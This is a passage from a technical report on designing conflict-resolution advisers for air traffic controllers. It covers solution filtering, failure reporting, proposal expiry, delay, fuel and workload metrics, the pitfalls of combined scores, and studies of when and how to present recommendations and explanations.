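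Pareto dominance removes poor solutions but leaves the near-copies. It removes the delayed 10-degree turn, because the immediate 9-degree turn is shorter and leaves more distance between the aircraft. It keeps the other four, because each increase in distance flown adds separation. It would also keep the controller's own plan, an immediate 10-degree turn, for the same reason.

If the system picks the three solutions that add the least distance, it offers right turns of 7, 8 and 9 degrees, all by the eastbound aircraft. Their flying times differ by less than five seconds, and each is a slightly smaller version of the turn the controller already intends. If the controller has a reason not to turn that aircraft right, all three are useless.

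This happens often, because a small change to a manoeuvre usually changes its cost only slightly. For example, in Erzberger and colleagues' method for detours, the aircraft flies to an extra waypoint and then back to its route. All the waypoints that cause the same delay lie on an ellipse with the aircraft and the point of return as its foci, and those that cause slightly more delay lie on a slightly larger ellipse just outside it. Such detours account for about 80 of the 128 trial plans in their program, the Autoresolver.

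A better way to make the short list is to group the solutions by kind and keep the best of each group. It works well enough to define a kind by which aircraft moves, in which dimension and in which direction. With two aircraft that can each turn left or right, climb or descend, and speed up or slow down, there are 12 groups, most of which will be empty in practice. In the example, the small right turns form one group and the westbound turn another. The controller's plan belongs to the first group, so the westbound turn is the only real alternative, even though it is the longest.

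Changing the weights in a scoring formula does not replace this grouping. Zou and colleagues tested a version of their search that balances delay against separation, and a designer could run it with several weights to get routes ranging from the quickest to the one with the widest separation. The trade-off was clear with two aircraft, but with 20, failed searches offset much of the gain. All the routes would also be turns by the same aircraft.

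Discarding every dominated solution can also be a mistake, because dominance depends on which measures the system includes. The delayed 10-degree turn would not have been dominated if the system had counted the extra minute before the controller needs to act. In simulations with the Autoresolver, pilots often asked for a descent when it offered a climb, because of turbulence or fuel, which the algorithm did not consider. A system that had discarded the descent for causing a few more seconds of delay would have had no descent to offer them. It is safer to apply Pareto dominance within each kind of solution and to keep the best dominated solution of another kind in case the operator asks for it.

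How many alternatives the system should show depends on how busy the controller is. Pérez-Castán and colleagues interviewed nine controllers from air traffic services in several countries after trials in Malmö. Many wanted several alternatives when traffic was light or moderate, and some would accept a single solution under high workload if they trusted the system. Nine interviews are too few to settle the number, but they support computing the full list every time and varying only how many alternatives the controller sees.

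### When the search finds nothing

A failed search shows only that none of the solutions the system tried was acceptable. Erzberger's resolver failed on some arrival conflicts because it did not allow delays over five minutes. AWARE's tool leaves out headings and speeds, and Mallard stops after three changes. A message that no solution exists would therefore often be false, and it could discourage a controller from looking for one.

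The display should instead list the kinds of manoeuvre the system tested, the aircraft or rule that blocked each one, and the kinds it did not test. In the AWARE example, one aircraft at the level between the conflicting pair blocked most of the options. Knowing this, a controller could consider moving that third aircraft, which a resolver working only on the conflicting pair would never suggest. If a solution fails only because of an adjustable limit, such as the five-minute delay, the display should include the solution and state the limit.

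Existing designs differ in what they do when they fail to find a solution. Pérez-Castán and colleagues' tool keeps the conflict warning on the screen and leaves the solution to the controller. Erzberger's resolver tries again every two minutes as the conflict approaches. On its last attempt, it requires the new trajectory to be conflict-free for only 5 minutes instead of 12. If that also fails, it passes the conflict to a separate short-range safety system. Mallard sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts the controller, which Kent and colleagues count as a failure.

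An adviser should immediately report its first failure to find a solution, while the controller still has time to use options that the software lacks, and then keep searching in the background. If it later relaxes its requirements, it must state this in the proposal, because a solution that is free of conflicts for only five minutes may lead to another conflict in the sixth.

### Why a proposal needs an expiry time

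By the time the controller reads a proposal, the aircraft have moved from the positions the system used to compute it. After 20 seconds, the 7-degree turn no longer gives the head-on pair the required 7 miles. If the radio call takes 17.7 seconds, the upper limit that Chen and colleagues use, the controller has about two seconds to accept the proposal. The 8-degree turn leaves almost a minute and the 9-degree turn more than a minute and a half. The smallest turn thus expires first, which is a good reason to include the time left for a decision when comparing solutions.

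Pérez-Castán and colleagues keep each proposal valid for 30 seconds. Their tool tests each manoeuvre with a start now, after 15 seconds and after 30 seconds, and classifies it as conflict-free only if all three trajectories are clear. It recalculates from the latest predictions after 30 seconds. The test is sensible, but 30 seconds is too long if the limit applies to the controller's decision. If a controller accepts after 29 seconds and needs 17.7 seconds for the call, the aircraft would start turning after about 47 seconds, later than any start the tool has tested. To stay within the tested range, the controller would have to accept within about 12 seconds, or the tool would have to test later starts.

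Sometimes a solution arrives too late to be of much use. *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026) describes a method for moving traffic out of the way of an aircraft that suddenly needs priority, such as one making an emergency landing. It reports a feasible solution in all 575 test cases, but in 6.5% of them the instruction came less than 35 seconds before the predicted conflict. If a controller had to review and relay it, with the long delays that Chen and colleagues assume, less than 15 seconds would remain for the manoeuvre. An adviser's success rate should therefore count only solutions that the operator still has time to use.

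Mallard reduces the problem by tying later instructions to aircraft positions instead of the clock. For example, an aircraft returns to its route once it has passed the other one, whether this happens early or late. This keeps the later steps of a plan valid when the wind changes, but the first step still has a deadline.

At the deadline, the system should check the solution again. If it is still safe, the proposal can stay on the screen with a new expiry time, so the controller does not have to read it twice. If it is no longer safe, the system should visibly withdraw it. If a controller clicks to accept just as a proposal expires, the click should trigger a new check before any clearance goes to the aircraft.

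## Stating the alternatives in delay, distance, fuel and workload

A controller who has perhaps 20 seconds to choose among several valid solutions on the screen needs to see how each would affect delay, distance, fuel and workload. EASA names several measures for this but defines none of them. Two systems could therefore show different delays for the same turn because one measures delay to the edge of the sector and the other to the runway.

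### Distance, delay, fuel and level

Added distance is the length of the proposed path minus the length of the currently cleared path, both measured to the point where the paths rejoin. The planned lengths come from the flight plan and the clearances in the system. For checking the actual distance afterwards, *Methodologies for Calculating Delays* lists radar or the aircraft's own position broadcasts as the source in the air and datalink messages as the source on the ground.

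Delay needs a named point as well:

delay at P = predicted time over P on the proposed path − predicted time over P on the current path

The time for each leg is its length divided by the ground speed, so a longer path with a better wind can be faster. Chen and colleagues measure delay at the point where the aircraft leaves the sector. Delay at the next fix on the route is more useful to a controller who has to merge the aircraft with other traffic there, while the airline cares about delay at arrival. A minute lost at the fix causes no delay at arrival if the aircraft would have queued for the runway anyway, but it delays arrival by several minutes if the aircraft loses its place in the queue. Delay at the next fix is easier to predict, but delay at arrival matters more, so the display should label which one it shows.

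Even for past flights, delay figures depend on who measures them. EUROCONTROL's *Air traffic delay* reports that delay from flow management is higher in the airlines' figures than in those of the Network Manager, which balances traffic and capacity across Europe. When the system subtracts one plan's delay from another's, the choice of baseline cancels out. But the baseline affects each figure when the display shows the plans' delays separately, and a controller may then compare a delay measured against the timetable with one measured against the last clearance.

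Extra fuel is the fuel flow added up over the proposed path, minus the same sum for the current path. For a short detour at one level and speed, this is the fuel flow multiplied by the delay. The flow depends on the aircraft's type, weight, level and speed, and the usual source in Europe is BADA, EUROCONTROL's aircraft performance model. A control centre knows the type but usually not the weight, for which the airline has better data. Even the fuel figures in EUROCONTROL's *IFR flight information per market segment* don't account for an aircraft getting lighter as it burns fuel.

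Time away from the preferred level is the number of minutes the aircraft spends at any other level. A better measure multiplies those minutes by the difference in feet, because flying 4,000 feet too low burns far more extra fuel than flying 1,000 feet too low. The preferred level is normally the one in the flight plan, although the most economical level rises during the flight as the aircraft gets lighter.

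Chen and colleagues point out that, at constant speed and level, delay is proportional to both added distance and extra fuel. For a turn, the distance and fuel figures therefore add no information to the delay, which is all a busy controller needs to see. A level change, however, can burn extra fuel without adding distance or delay.

### What a minute costs the airline

The standard European figures come from the University of Westminster. Cook and Tanner (2015), in *European airline delay cost reference values*, give the cost of a delay for 15 aircraft types by length and phase of flight. These are their middle estimates for an Airbus A320, in 2014 euros and without the delays it passes on to later flights:

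| Length of delay | At the gate | En route | En route, per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | €90 | €260 | €52 |
| 15 minutes | €450 | €960 | €64 |
| 30 minutes | €1,390 | €2,420 | €81 |
| 60 minutes | €4,590 | €6,650 | €111 |

Delay in the air costs more than delay on the ground, mainly because the engines are burning fuel. Long delays cost more per minute because passengers miss connections and the airline has to rebook, feed or compensate them. An hour of delay en route costs €10,410 when knock-on delays to later flights are included.

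The figures are old but still in use. IATA, the airlines' trade association, used them, raised to 2025 prices, in *Air traffic control delays in Europe* (2026). According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, a project called BEACON has since updated the values, which it calls a de facto industry standard. *Delay Cost Model Software* (Cordellino, Vascotto and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that calculates them, but it covers only delay at the gate. En-route fuel, which a developer of a conflict adviser would need, is left for a future extension.

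The passenger costs are the least certain part and often the largest. Cook and Tanner consulted more than 400 airlines and other airspace users, got little response, and raised the older passenger figures by 8.8% for inflation. The shortest delay they list is five minutes, but most solutions to a conflict differ by seconds. Scaled down in proportion, a ten-second delay en route would cost about €9. Ten seconds does not make passengers miss connections, so the true cost is probably closer to the cost of the fuel and some wear on the aircraft.

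The average cost of flow-management delay is a poor basis for valuing ten seconds, because aircraft spend nearly all of this delay on the ground and the average includes the long delays that cost the most per minute. EUROCONTROL's *High-level Summary Report on Preliminary ACE 2024 Data* (2025) puts the cost to airspace users at €3.9 billion for 29.6 million minutes in 2024, or about €132 a minute. Using that average would give a much higher value of €22 for ten seconds.

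American figures can mislead in a similar way. Airlines for America's *U.S. Passenger Carrier Delay Costs* (2025) puts the average cost of a minute of taxiing or flying at $100.76 in 2024. This includes $35.23 for crew and $10.19 for aircraft ownership, neither of which changes much if a flight lands ten seconds later. Fuel and maintenance together cost $51.36 a minute, or about $9 for ten seconds.

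An airline's own valuation of time is in its cost index, a number that the crew enter in the flight management computer. It is the cost of a minute of flight time, leaving out fuel, divided by the cost of a kilogram of fuel. The computer uses it to choose the speed that minimises

fuel + cost index × time

A cost index of zero gives the speed that burns the least fuel, and a higher one makes the aircraft fly faster. An adviser could use the same formula to express a proposal's total penalty in kilograms of fuel, as extra fuel plus cost index times delay. If an A320 burns 40 kilograms a minute and has a cost index of 30 kilograms a minute, a minute of delay is equivalent to 70 kilograms of fuel. At Cook and Tanner's middle fuel price of €0.80 a kilogram, that is €56, close to their €52.

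The cost index is hard to obtain because airlines tend to treat it as confidential, and it can change during the flight. In a simulation for the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Study report* (2013), flights to a large European hub changed their cost index in the air to reduce their delay to ten minutes, which saved a considerable amount per flight on average. A value that the airline sent before departure may therefore be wrong by the time a conflict arises.

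### Workload

Workload has no natural unit. The simplest substitute is the number of instructions and coordination calls a plan requires, which the system can count directly from the plan. A turn needs two instructions, one to leave the route and one to return. One decision and two radio calls take 22 seconds of the controller's time using Chen and colleagues' average times, and 38 seconds using their upper limits.

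Counting instructions works well for comparing a plan of two instructions with a plan of five. It doesn't distinguish the 5-degree and 10-degree turns for the head-on pair, because both need two instructions and 22 seconds. The controller can attend to other traffic for a while after the 10-degree turn, but the 5-degree turn leaves a margin of 0.2 miles, so the controller has to keep checking the pair for more than seven minutes. The count leaves out this monitoring, which is much of what a controller would experience as work.

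Converting the count to time adds another problem, because the time reserved for a controller's tasks can differ from the time used. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the reserved slots filled up to 79.8% of the controller's time, but the simulated controller used less than 49.1%. A display could label either figure "workload". Neither includes time for watching traffic or thinking ahead, and no human controller took part, so the simulations cannot show which figure is closer to how busy a person would have felt.

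Complexity measures describe the traffic and leave out the controller's actions. A typical measure, often called dynamic density, is a weighted sum of how many aircraft there are, how many are climbing or descending, how many are changing heading, and how many pairs are close together. Researchers usually set the weights by fitting the sum to controllers' workload ratings. The number of aircraft alone generally explains much of the variation in the ratings, and the other terms explain some more, but a large part remains unexplained. Weights fitted to one sector also tend to fit another less well.

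These measures would reflect the difference that the instruction count misses, provided they include pairs of aircraft that pass within, say, 10 miles of each other. Their main weakness is that they describe a whole sector over several minutes, so one aircraft's turn may change the sum by less than its usual error. They are better suited to deciding whether a sector can take more work than to choosing between two headings.

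Ratings come closest to what the controller experiences because the controller reports it directly. On a common five-point scale, controllers press a button every few minutes to indicate anything from boredom to overload. But people use such scales differently, and the prompt itself is an interruption. Controllers also can't rate a solution they haven't tried, so the system can't display a rating for a proposal. Developers can collect ratings in a simulator, where controllers solve the same conflict in different ways, and use them to find out how much a coordination call or a narrow margin adds to workload.

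Until someone has done that for a given sector, it is more honest to show the number of instructions, the number of calls to other sectors and the minutes of close monitoring than to combine them into one score. A controller can also dispute "2 instructions, watch for 7 minutes" more easily than a workload score of 0.43.

### The head-on pair with three options

The two airliners are again 120 miles apart when one of them turns by an angle a. It holds the heading until it is level with the halfway point, then turns back and rejoins its route at the same angle. The closest approach is 120 × sin(a/2), as before, and the cost of the detour is

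added distance = 120 × (1/cos a − 1)

This follows from the triangle that the aircraft flies. Each half of the detour covers 60 miles of the original route along a slanting line, so its length is 60/cos a. At 8 miles a minute, a 5-degree turn adds 0.46 miles and 3.4 seconds, and a 10-degree turn adds 1.85 miles and 13.9 seconds. (If the aircraft turns back at the moment it passes the other one, about seven seconds earlier, the 10-degree figure is 1.82 miles.)

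Now suppose the traffic on the level below has cleared, so the aircraft can descend 1,000 feet. It descends at once, stays there until the other aircraft has passed, and is back at its original level after ten minutes. Assume it burns 1% more fuel at the lower level, and that the fuel saved in the descent roughly offsets the extra fuel used in the climb back. The table gives a point value for each measure, with a plausible range in brackets.

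| Measure | 5-degree turn | 10-degree turn | Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest approach | 5.2 miles (4.2–5.2) | 10.5 miles (9.4–10.5) | 0 miles sideways, 1,000 feet vertically |
| Added distance | 0.5 miles | 1.9 miles | None |
| Delay where the paths rejoin | 3 seconds (2–4) | 14 seconds (9–16) | None |
| Extra fuel | 2 kg (1–3) | 9 kg (6–10) | 4 kg (4–12) |
| Time away from preferred level | None | None | 10 minutes (10–30) |
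| Cost to the airline | €3 | €12 | €3 (3–10) |
| Instructions | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Calls to the next sector | None | None | None, or 1 if the aircraft is still low at the boundary |
| Latest start | After 20 seconds | After almost 4 minutes | After 5–6 minutes |

The cost of the turns is based on Cook and Tanner's figure of €52 per minute of delay. The descent causes no delay, so that method would price it at zero, and the table uses its fuel cost instead.

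The lower ends of the separation ranges come from the 8-knot crosswind error described earlier. The delay ranges depend on how the aircraft returns. If the controller sends it directly to a waypoint 200 miles beyond the halfway point, the 10-degree turn adds 9 seconds. If a busy controller turns it back a minute late, the turn adds 16 seconds. For the descent, the upper figures apply if nobody clears the aircraft to climb for half an hour.

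Without the ranges, the table would mislead in two places. The 5-degree turn passes the separation check at 5.2 miles but fails at the bottom of its range. The descent seems to burn less than half as much fuel as the 10-degree turn, but the ranges overlap, and the outcome depends on when a controller, possibly in another sector, finds time to clear the climb. Fuel is therefore not a good basis for ranking these two.

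The smaller turn therefore saves about ten seconds and leaves the controller a margin of 0.2 miles to watch. The display should show this comparison, rounded to whole seconds and miles, because the prediction is less precise than a figure like "13.9 seconds" implies.

### How a single score reverses the ranking

Many systems combine the measures into one number so they can sort the solutions. A simple score, where lower is better, has the same form as the one that Chen and colleagues use:

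score = delay in seconds − w × miles of separation above the minimum

The weight w is the number of seconds of delay that the designers would accept for one more mile of separation.

| Weight | 5-degree turn | 10-degree turn | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second per mile | 3.2 | 8.4 | 5-degree turn |
| 3 seconds per mile | 2.7 | −2.5 | 10-degree turn |

The ranking reverses at a weight of 2 seconds per mile. Nothing about the traffic determines whether a weight of 1 or 3 is right, and a controller who sees only the ranking cannot tell that it depends on the choice of weight. Chen and colleagues left the effect of changing their weight to future studies. A developer should at least publish the weights at which common rankings reverse, and the system could mark a ranking as a close call when a modest change in the weights would reverse it.

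The descent does not fit this score, because its separation is vertical. If the formula treats 1,000 feet as a margin of zero, the descent gets the same score as a pass at exactly 5 miles. But controllers routinely separate aircraft by exactly 1,000 feet, because aircraft hold their levels accurately, whereas they avoid aiming for 5.1 miles.

Airlines can disagree on the ranking too. The 5-degree turn is equivalent to 2.3 kg of fuel plus 0.057 kg times the cost index, and a ten-minute descent is equivalent to 4 kg. An airline would therefore prefer the turn if its cost index is below 30 and the descent if it is higher. These amounts are trivial, but the same calculation for a large reroute can involve tonnes of fuel.

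A score that adds up delay, distance and fuel also counts the same effect three times when an aircraft turns at constant speed, which gives separation less influence on the score. Delay and distance are also linked across the whole network. *The interdependency between the environment and capacity KPIs* (2023) uses a statistical model of European traffic and finds that each additional minute of average en-route flow delay per flight is associated with a rise of 0.14 percentage points in the measure of extra distance flown.

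Some designers avoid choosing units by rescaling every measure from 0 for the best solution on the list to 1 for the worst. The ranking then depends on what else is on the list. With equal weights and only the two turns listed, they tie, because each is best on one measure and worst on the other. If the list also includes a poor detour that takes two minutes and passes at 7 miles, the time scale runs from 3 seconds to two minutes. The two turns then score almost the same on time, and the 10-degree turn wins easily.

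Leaving separation out of the score is safer. The system would first reject any solution whose separation range falls below the minimum, then show the separation, delay and workload of the rest side by side. Controllers give the separation margin a lot of weight, so a ranking that gives up some of it to save a few seconds is unlikely to persuade them. If the list needs an order, the system can sort by one visible measure and let the controller choose a different one.

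### Who bears the cost

The measures in the table affect different people, which a single total does not show. The airline pays for fuel and flying time, the controller does the monitoring and makes the calls, and the next sector's controller may receive an aircraft at an unexpected level.

If the controller chooses the descent and leaves the aircraft low until it reaches the boundary, the sector saves one instruction. However, the next sector gets a coordination call and has to find room for the climb, and the airline burns up to 8 kilograms more fuel. Many systems measure everything at the sector exit, so they would count the saved instruction and miss these other effects. The calculation should therefore continue until the aircraft is back on its planned route and at its planned level, and should show the next sector's work separately.

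These calculations usually leave out passengers' time. IATA estimates that delays caused by European air traffic services cost €17.5 billion between 2015 and 2025, including €6.6 billion for passengers' lost time. At IATA's figure of €22.34 an hour for personal travel, ten seconds for 150 passengers are worth about €10, slightly more than the airline's cost. It is doubtful that anyone values ten seconds at all, but including passengers' time would double the apparent benefit of the smaller turn.

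The controller's time also costs money. EUROCONTROL's 2024 data show 17,584 controllers on operational duty, with employment costs of €3.46 billion, or nearly €200,000 each. If each works 1,300 hours a year at the screen, a minute costs about €2.50. The €9 that the 5-degree turn saves the airline would then pay for less than four minutes of a controller's full attention, and the pair needs watching for twice as long, though not continuously. The €2.50 figure means little in a quiet sector, because the controller is there anyway, and is too low in a busy one, because attention spent on this pair is unavailable for other aircraft.

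The choice of aircraft also decides which airline pays. Turning the eastbound aircraft puts the whole cost on its operator, and a system that always moves the aircraft with the lower cost per minute would repeatedly put the cost on airlines with small aircraft. The display can show the total cost for both flights, but developers should also check over many conflicts whether the same operators keep bearing it.

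### Trajectory option sets

For larger decisions, the FAA lets an airline state its costs in advance through a trajectory option set, a list of acceptable routes for one flight. The airline gives its preferred route a relative cost of zero and every other route a relative cost in minutes. A relative cost of 15 means the airline would accept up to 15 minutes of ground delay to keep its preferred route. The figure can cover fuel, crew hours, missed connections or anything else, and the airline does not have to explain it.

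Traffic managers use the lists when weather or congestion limits the number of flights through some area. They set the capacity, and the FAA's software takes the flights in the order in which they would reach the area. For each one, it finds the ground delay that every listed route would need, adds the relative cost, and assigns the route with the lowest total. For one flight, the calculation might look like this:

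| Route | Relative cost | Ground delay needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0 minutes | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Northern reroute | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Southern reroute | 35 minutes | None | 35 minutes |

The flight gets the northern reroute. A system that minimised only delay would have chosen the southern one, which lets the aircraft leave on time but costs the airline the equivalent of ten more minutes. An airline can also attach conditions to a route, such as how much notice it needs to load extra fuel. A flight without a list of alternative routes has only its filed route and must accept whatever delay that route requires.

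The weighting problem remains, but the airline now sets the weights, and it knows its costs better than anyone else. IATA's *Air traffic control delays in the US* notes that reroutes add miles, fuel and labour hours. Their effect on an airline depends on details that no traffic manager can see. NASA has also used such lists for live departures from the Dallas area.

The method treats every minute of ground delay as equally expensive, but Cook and Tanner's figures show that the cost per minute rises steeply as the delay grows. With knock-on effects included, a delay at the gate costs an A320 operator €1,820 for 30 minutes, €8,350 for 60 and €22,920 for 90. For a punctual flight, a €1,820 reroute therefore costs as much as waiting 30 minutes. Once a flight is an hour late, each further minute costs almost €490, so the same reroute costs less than waiting another four minutes. A dispatcher has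 to update the relative costs as the delay grows, or the software will keep a late flight waiting when the airline would much rather take the longer route.

A tactical controller has no time to ask an airline for a list, but the airline could send a few standing values with the flight plan, such as how many seconds of delay it would accept to avoid ten minutes at a lower level. The adviser could then use these values to compare a turn with a descent. They would cover only the airline's costs, so the controller would still need to see separation and workload next to them.

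## When to show an alternative and how to argue for it

A controller who has not yet chosen a turn may adopt a proposal without considering other options, but one who is about to call the pilot already has a plan and will want a reason to drop it. The timing of a proposal therefore affects the decision, whatever delay and fuel figures come with it.

Designers can choose between three orders of work:

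- The system recommends first. It displays a solution as soon as it detects the problem, and the operator accepts it or looks for a better one.
- The operator plans first. The system then criticises the plan and offers an alternative if it has one. EASA describes this order in its explanation of HF-05.
- The system supplies consequences while the operator is still thinking. It shows what each option would mean for time, fuel or separation, but doesn't pick one.

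### The flight-planning experiments

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested three versions of a tool for rerouting flights around bad weather. Thirty airline pilots, ten per version, solved the same four cases.

In the sketching version, pilots clicked on navigation points to draw a route, and the computer filled in the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. In the second version, they could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route within them. The third version added an automatic recommendation at the start of each case, based on the assumption that the pilot would accept no turbulence or precipitation.

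| Choice, out of ten pilots | Sketching only | Route on request | Automatic recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: the computer's route, which was reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 2: missed the efficient northern route | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 3: the computer's route, which was poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 4: the computer's route, slightly quicker but in the direction the storm was moving | 5 | 5 | 7 |

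Case 3 tested how pilots respond to bad advice. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain, so it recommended an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could have grown together. A western route was safer. Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, report on the same 30 pilots and stress that one design led four times as many of them to accept a poor plan, but that ratio compares four pilots with one. If the designs made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 30% of the time.

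Case 1 is stronger evidence that a recommendation changes decisions, because its difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Most pilots who sketched their own route stayed further from the storm than the computer's route did. They had to choose each leg separately, so they zoomed in on the bend around the storm and considered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most pilots who had a computer-generated route looked at it on the national map and saw no problem.

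Nine of the ten pilots who received the computer's recommendation in Case 3 worked out at least one route of a different kind. Several examined the western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence near the end, and then chose the computer's route without examining it as critically. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

The sketching pilots, who worked without recommendations, sometimes chose slower or less fuel-efficient routes. In Case 2, four of the ten flew south of the storm into headwinds, which took about 8 minutes longer and used 3% more fuel. Three pilots in that group had never opened the wind display. In Case 3, one sketching pilot flew all the way around the storm and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed.

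Whether recommending first is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is poor and how much harm poor advice does. In Case 2, the automatic recommendation spared four pilots in ten an 8-minute detour. In Case 3, three more pilots in ten chose the dangerous route when they received the automatic recommendation. If those rates held generally and one recommendation in 20 was poor, each additional dangerous choice would be offset by about 25 avoided detours, or 200 minutes of flying. Groups of ten are too small for a precise figure, but the harm from flying between two severe thunderstorms could easily outweigh that saving.

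*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. Drawing on both groups, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) conclude in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* that an early recommendation influences how people assess the situation as well as how they judge the alternatives. Leaving the final decision to a person is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the recommendation has already shaped that person's view of the problem.

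EASA describes a system that criticises a plan the pilot has already made, but none of the three versions did this. *Weasel*, a paper by Hayes, Larson and Ravinder on a military planning tool, notes that poor advice seemed to do less harm when people had first explored the problem themselves. It adds that the flight-planning researchers suggested criticism of the user's own plan as a remedy but did not test it. The case for letting the operator plan first is therefore plausible, but these experiments provide little direct evidence for it.

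### Choosing a diversion airport

Pilots who have to divert, for example because a passenger is ill, usually have minutes to choose an airport. For *Resilience Through Appropriation* (2023), Zhang and colleagues interviewed professional pilots about two simple prototypes to support this decision. One ranked airports by criteria the pilot set, and the other unobtrusively pointed out facts the pilot should know. The pilots said they would not trust either kind of tool blindly, but they rejected features designed to adjust their trust at the moment of decision. They wanted support throughout the decision and the ability to direct the tool.

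In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), Zhang and colleagues compared recommendations with continuous support in a realistic setting with 32 professional pilots. Continuous support helps with the steps that lead to a decision, so pilots reason forwards from the situation to a choice of airport. With a recommendation, they tend to start from the answer and work backwards to check it. Continuous support helped pilots consider factors the system did not account for, and they decided faster when it was combined with recommendations. However, their forward reasoning could easily break down.

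This result suggests that the order of work matters more than whether the system makes a recommendation. A pilot who has followed the weather at three nearby airports can check a recommendation quickly. If the recommendation comes first, the pilot has to collect the same information afterwards, with one airport already in mind.

### Evaluative AI

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that decision support should stop centring on recommendations. People tend either to accept a recommendation without much thought or to dismiss it, and an explanation only justifies the system's choice without helping them assess the options they have in mind. Miller proposes "evaluative AI", in which the person chooses which options to consider and the system gives evidence for and against each, including options it would rank low.

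Evaluative AI as Miller describes it takes time to use, because evidence for and against three headings takes much longer to read than a single heading. *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022) quotes an expert who said that controllers have "one second to understand the proposal". A dispatcher with half an hour to plan a route around a storm could use evaluative AI, but a tactical controller with a busy sector could not.

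People can only ask about options they have thought of. In Case 3, the one sketching pilot who chose the dangerous route had a tool much like the one Miller favours. It calculated the consequences of whatever he drew, but he picked one navigation point after another, each time avoiding the nearest storm, and never considered the western route. EASA wrote HF-05 for this kind of fixation, and a system that only evaluates the options an operator names would not correct it.

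For a tactical controller, a reduced version of Miller's idea seems more practical. The system evaluates only the trial plan the controller is already considering and shows the result next to it. It adds a second line with an alternative only if the evaluation reveals a serious weakness, so in most cases the controller has just one short line to read.

### What an argument should contain

People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) apply this point from Miller's earlier work to air traffic control and conclude that an explanation should also cover why the system did not choose the option the controller had considered. A useful argument for an alternative therefore starts from the operator's own plan and explains why the system proposes something else.

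For the head-on pair, if the controller plans the 5-degree turn and the system prefers 10 degrees, the display could show this:

- Your 5° turn: 5.2 miles, below 5 if the crosswind is 2 knots off
- 10° turn: 10.5 miles, 10 seconds longer

The two lines compare the plans by the distance between the aircraft, which is the deciding difference. They leave out fuel and added distance because these would not change the decision. They also include the assumption behind the argument, that the smaller turn is sufficient only if the wind forecast is accurate to within about 2 knots and the turn starts within 20 seconds. A controller who could be sure of both would be right to keep the smaller turn, but nobody can rule out a 2-knot error in the forecast.

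In other cases, the controller may know that the assumption is wrong. For example, the system might propose the 1,000-foot descent to save fuel when the controller plans a 10-degree turn. The descent burns less fuel than the turn only if the aircraft returns to its original level within about 23 minutes, so a controller who expects the next sector to keep the aircraft low for half an hour can reject the proposal at once.

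The same information could have helped the pilots in Case 3. The computer recommended the eastern route under its default limits of no turbulence and no precipitation, but switched to the western one once a pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation. A note that the recommendation depended on the default limits would have shown how weak the support for it was. The note would not have revealed the underlying error of treating the forecast as certain, because a system can only report assumptions its designers have represented in it.

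A list of the factors that influenced the system is a poor argument for an alternative. According to Fennedy and colleagues, the European project ARTIMATION showed controllers charts of the factors behind a predicted take-off delay, and the controllers objected that the factors had little operational relevance. The charts explained how the software predicted the delay but did not relate the prediction to anything the controllers might do.

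### Computing the answer to "why not mine?"

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans through Model Restrictions*, describe a general method for planning software. It does not require the software to inspect its own reasoning. The system plans again with the user's choice forced in, and then compares the two results. For the head-on pair, it would work like this:

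1. Turn the controller's question into a constraint, such as "the eastbound aircraft turns right 5 degrees now".
2. Add the constraint to the planner's model of the traffic and leave everything else unchanged.
3. Search for the best plan that satisfies it.
4. Compare this plan with the original proposal and show the differences that matter.

The controller can then ask about another option, and the process repeats. If no safe plan includes the controller's choice, the display can show what blocks it. If the system finds a safe plan that includes the choice but is worse than the original proposal, it can argue for the proposal by showing how the two plans differ. The new plan may also be better than the proposal, because fast planners don't search every possibility, and the system should then withdraw its proposal.

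The planner's options depend on how much of the controller's plan the constraint fixes. If it fixes only the eastbound aircraft's 5-degree turn, the planner may repair the plan by also turning the westbound aircraft 5 degrees to its right. If no other traffic is in the way, the two small turns give the same 10.5 miles of separation as one 10-degree turn and add half as much distance in total. But they need four instructions instead of two, which raises the controller's time from 22 seconds to about 42.

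The system should first evaluate the controller's plan exactly as it stands. If the controller asks about turning one aircraft and that plan leaves almost no margin, a comparison that uses a repaired version would hide the problem. If the plan is weak, the system can then look for the smallest change that repairs it. A controller may well find "also turn the westbound aircraft" easier to accept than a completely different solution.

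The system finds the assumption that would reverse the result by changing one input at a time and repeating the comparison until the ranking changes or a plan fails. Here the inputs are the wind, the start of the turn and, for the descent, the time spent at the lower level. Each run takes a fraction of a second with the faster algorithms described earlier, so the system can prepare the answer before anyone asks. It should display only the assumption most likely to fail, since a long list would take too long to read.

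### What controllers want explained

Fennedy and colleagues asked eight licensed controllers from four countries whether they needed explanations. In online sessions of 2 to 3.5 hours, the controllers imagined a busy sector in which an AI system proposed turning one aircraft and changing the level of another. They then considered 11 reasons for wanting an explanation.

| Situation | Controllers who wanted an explanation, out of eight |
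|---|---|
| Writing a report afterwards | 8 |
| Justifying the decision to a supervisor | 7 |
| Learning from the system | 6 |
| The system treated two similar conflicts differently | 6 |
| The controller disagreed with the system | 4 |
| The controller agreed with the system | 1, and only on demand |

Demand was highest for tasks away from live traffic. The controllers ranked reports and conversations with supervisors as the least important of the 11 purposes and safety as the most important, though the differences were not statistically significant.

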